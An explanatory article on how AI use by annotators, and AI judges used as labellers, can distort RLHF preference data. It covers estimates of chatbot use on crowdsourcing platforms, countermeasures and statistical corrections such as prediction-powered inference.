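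In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses the comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which answer people prefer. The reward model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the gap between two scores determines how often people choose the first answer:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

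A gap of 0 means people choose each answer half the time, and a gap of 2 means they choose the first one 88% of the time. If annotators prefer the first answer in 62% of comparisons, training pushes the gap toward 0.49. If AI influence raises this figure to 70%, training pushes the gap toward 0.85.

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a popular alternative, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but is based on the same assumption about choices.

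AI can influence these comparisons in several ways:

- A language model usually writes both answers, so people can choose only between answers it tends to produce. This is selective exposure.
- An annotator may ask a chatbot which answer is better. This is immediate influence, and the developer may not know about it.
- The developer may have an AI model, called an AI judge, supply the labels itself. AI judges are cheap, but they tend to favor longer answers, answers shown first and answers from models like themselves.

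*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) explains how the first of these limits what a reward model can learn. If a language model always answers work questions formally, the comparisons cannot show whether people would prefer an informal answer. A recommender that never shows filmed operas creates the same problem.

They also point out that the people who judge the answers often write the prompts too. Medical experts ask specialized questions, get answers full of jargon and may like them, so a reward model could wrongly learn that everyone likes jargon. They propose that developers deliberately vary particular features of the answers. Banning chatbots from annotation does not solve either problem.

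### How often annotators use AI

The best-known early estimate of language model use among crowd workers comes from Veselovsky and co-authors, who in 2023 asked workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk to summarize texts. Using a text classifier and keystroke records, they estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

More recent estimates vary widely by platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival platform. They looked for signs such as pasted text to identify people who had used a language model for at least one written answer. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) analyzed keystrokes from three other studies on Prolific. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026)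 compared 13 companies that supply survey participants. Prolific funded that study and created its detection tool, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*

| Source of participants | When | Sample | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, summaries | 2023 estimate | – | 33–46% |
| Prolific, three studies | May–July 2025 | 928 people | About 9% |
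| Prolific, drone survey | July–August 2025 | 50 people | 8% |
| Mechanical Turk, drone survey | July–August 2025 | 49 people | 84% |
| Twelve companies | 2026 report | About 4,800 responses | Under 1% |
| A thirteenth company | 2026 report | 400 responses | About 16% |

The drone survey's samples are small, with 95% intervals of roughly 3–19% for Prolific and 71–91% for Mechanical Turk, but the difference between the platforms is far too large to be chance. The researchers could not confirm who had used AI, or distinguish someone who had a chatbot write an answer from someone who used it to correct their grammar.

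Other commonly quoted figures don't directly measure how many respondents use AI in a given survey. Zulkey (2024), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that a third of online survey takers say they have used tools like ChatGPT to answer questions, which doesn't mean that a third do so in any one survey. CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms* reports that nearly half of the respondents in a Max Planck Institute study copied and pasted. People also copy text for other reasons, so this figure is better read as an upper bound on AI use.

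The studies behind these estimates looked mainly at written responses, where a chatbot saves the most effort, and none directly measured AI use in comparisons between chatbot answers. An annotator who only clicks on the better answer has less reason to use a chatbot, but is also harder to catch.

### Countermeasures and their errors

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, suspected use fell from 4 of 50 people to none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The keystroke studies found AI use of about 9% despite measures to deter cheating.

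Blocking copy and paste makes cheating harder work, but people can still type out a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin found that blocking pasting on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected AI use but lowered data quality. Veselovsky and co-authors found that blocking pasting and displaying the question as an image reduced AI use but did not eliminate it.

Keystroke records can show that someone submitted 80 words after pressing only ten keys. In the Prolific studies, the researchers checked each flagged response by hand to see whether the person could have typed it. Such records are good evidence of pasting, but they can't show where the text came from, and they miss people who retype a chatbot's answer. Comparisons often include no written text to check. Requiring a written reason for each choice would provide some, but would take more paid time.

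A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on how common AI use is. *Authenticity checks* reports that Prolific's own tests of an earlier set of checks found a false-positive rate of 0.6% and a precision of 98.7%. If both figures describe the same test, AI must have written at least 30% of the responses in it. If AI had written only 100 of 10,000 responses, the same false-positive rate would flag about 59 honest responses, and precision would be only 63% even if the check caught all 100 AI responses.

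In February 2026, Prolific introduced a second check, for AI agents that complete surveys by themselves. The company says the check detected all five agents it tested. It covers every type of question, but it detects automated environments, so it might miss a person who consults a chatbot on their phone and then clicks an answer.

A developer could have annotators work in a supervised room without phones. This should prevent most chatbot use during the task, but it costs more and changes who takes part. In Xu and Malkin's in-person pilot, 88 student volunteers behaved differently from online workers. For example, they didn't browse other websites during the survey.

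Comparisons collected before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 avoid most of this problem without supervision. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, for example, has about 160,000 training comparisons from 2022. Such data can also predate any lasting effect of everyday chatbot use on people's tastes, an effect that supervision can't remove. But language models wrote the answers in these datasets too, and comparisons between the answers of 2022 models are weak evidence of how people would choose between those of today's models.

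Better evidence on deterrence may come from *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, a registered trial with a planned 4,000 participants. It randomly varies their pay, the use of prevention tools, and sanctions that combine moral persuasion with a financial penalty.

### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

If verified human labels are expensive, a developer can collect a small number and use them to measure the errors in a much larger set of AI labels. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. For the share of comparisons in which people prefer the first of two types of answer, the calculation is

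$$\text{corrected share} = \text{AI share on the large set} + \text{average (human − AI) difference on cases labeled by both}$$

Suppose an AI judge labels 10,000 comparisons between a detailed answer and a brief one, and prefers the detailed answer in 70%. Humans and the AI judge also label another 500 comparisons drawn at random from the same source. In these, the AI prefers the detailed answer 70% of the time and humans 62%. The corrected share is

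$$70\% + (62\% - 70\%) = 62\%$$

Here the correction gives the same estimate as the 500 human labels alone. Its potential benefit is precision, which depends on how often humans and the AI disagree on individual cases. If they disagree on 10% of cases, the differences have a variance of $0.10 - 0.08^2 = 0.0936$, and the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{10{,}000} + \frac{0.0936}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

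or 1.4 percentage points. The 500 human labels alone have a standard error of 2.2 points.

| Humans and AI disagree on | Standard error (percentage points) | Human labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of cases | 1.4 | About 1,130 |
| 20% of cases | 2.0 | About 580 |
| 30% of cases | 2.5 | About 390 |

With 30% disagreement, the estimate is worse with the AI labels than with the 500 human labels alone. The break-even point in this example is about 23%. More elaborate versions of the method give AI labels less weight when they are unreliable.

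The money saved can pay for better human labels. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 cents per label as an example price. At that price, 500 human labels cost $250 and 10,000 cost $5,000. Even if supervision made each label ten times as expensive, 500 would cost only $2,500.

This correction fails if AI influenced the human labels. The corrected share would be 62.6% if 8% of the 500 human labels were copied from a chatbot that agreed with the AI judge, and 68.7% if 84% were copied. In the second case, the correction would remove only a small part of the error. The humans therefore need to choose without help and before seeing the AI judge's label.

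### Correcting the training process

A language model needs more than one corrected percentage. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to the loss, the measure of error that training tries to minimize. With $N$ comparisons labeled only by AI and $n$ labeled by both, their corrected version of direct preference optimization minimizes

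$$\hat L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i^{\text{AI}} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\left(\ell_j^{\text{AI}} - \ell_j^{\text{human}}\right)$$

Here $\ell^{\text{AI}}$ is the loss on a comparison when training uses the AI's label, and $\ell^{\text{human}}$ is the loss when it uses the human's. The second term subtracts an estimate of how much the AI labels distort the loss.

The weight $w_j$ handles cases where the human labels come from an older dataset in which a different model wrote the answers. As in inverse propensity weighting, answers count for more if the current model is more likely to write them than the older one was. Weighting cannot account for answers that the older model would never have written.

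Xia and colleagues also develop a second method that estimates preferences directly, without the Bradley–Terry assumption. They prove that, under certain conditions, it gives more precise estimates than the human labels alone.

In their main tests, they reversed 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the correct labels for 20% of the comparisons. In a more realistic test, a small language model acted as the AI judge and a larger one stood in for the human. The table shows how often the trained model's output beat a comparison text. These results are for the first method, with the less random of the settings tested for summaries and dialogue.

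| Task | AI and human labels mixed, no correction | Corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue, small model as AI judge | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction recovered most of the lost performance in the first three tests and about 60% of it in the last. The second method had more mixed results. In one test on summaries, it won 67.8% of comparisons, while a simpler method without correction won 74.6%.

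These results are weaker evidence about real human preferences than they may appear. Only the second and third rows use original human labels as the correct ones, and an AI model scored the final outputs in every row. Random reversals also differ from the mistakes of an AI judge that consistently favors long answers. The results don't include a model trained only on the 20% of comparisons with correct labels, so they don't show how much the AI labels contributed. In the calculation for a single share, 40% disagreement would make using the AI labels worse than leaving them out.

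### Whether people know which answer they prefer

All of these methods treat unaided human choices as the standard. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how firmly people hold such choices. Fifty Prolific workers each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and had to explain some of their choices in writing. For four of the 20, the explanation page showed the answer the worker had rejected as the one they had selected. The workers failed to point out 91% of these 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

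People who don't notice a swap may still have had a real preference. In 34.5% of cases, the worker's explanation fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In 21% it fitted the swapped answer, and in 35.5% it was too vague to tell. Language models made these classifications, though Wu reports checking them by hand. The page also showed only one answer, so workers couldn't compare the two. The experiment doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because an ordinary platform would record the worker's original click and wouldn't swap the answers.

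The workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This is a more direct warning, though many of the pairs were probably close calls. Testing whether the same workers would make the same choices a week later would be more informative, and Wu lists this as future work.

Wu also trained small reward models on data with some labels reversed at random. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy on clean test comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. A developer could therefore easily overlook moderate contamination. If the test labels contained the same AI influence as the training labels, accuracy might not fall at all.

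Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable judgments in two existing datasets. In PRISM, a public collection of people's conversations with chatbots, the same person sometimes rated nearly the same answer to nearly the same prompt more than once. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 such pairs (20%). One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

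In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers report that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict (harmful or not) for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five annotators at a time and compared the majority verdicts of samples from the full group with those of samples from the more consistent half. In the detailed results, using only the more consistent half changed the verdict for 17 prompts, while using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The choice of annotators evidently matters in a small sample, but the comparison does not show that the more consistent half was right.

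Their measure of inconsistency compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. Someone who distinguishes serious privacy violations from trivial ones could therefore look inconsistent. The more consistent half also rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average, so removing the other half leaves a stricter group of raters.

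A safer check is to show annotators some of the same items again. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of items in a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeated items can reveal careless or unstable answers, but consistency is a poor test for AI use. A person who consults the same chatbot every time might pass easily, while in the keystroke studies on Prolific, people suspected of using AI were less consistent than others on questionnaires.

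### Useful information in stated preferences

A larger analysis of PRISM gives more evidence that human feedback contains real preferences. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity, were to them and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models. People who placed high priority on a quality tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on it. The relationship disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it doesn't merely reflect a general liking for good models.

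The same priorities did little to predict which measurable features of the text people rated highly. People who valued safety, for example, did not reliably give higher ratings to answers with more warnings. More specific requests were better predictors. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature measured, but the association was weaker among people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations. Because those requests came before the ratings, they can't simply be explanations people made up afterward.

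These findings come from a working paper. The researchers planned the analysis of model strengths as a secondary check, but they added the analysis of length requests later and describe it as exploratory. The findings concern averages across many people. Knowing a person's stated priorities or past ratings improved predictions of which answers they would prefer by at most 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from a better model of what people prefer in general. Participants had a median of six conversations each, which is too few to estimate one person's tastes well.
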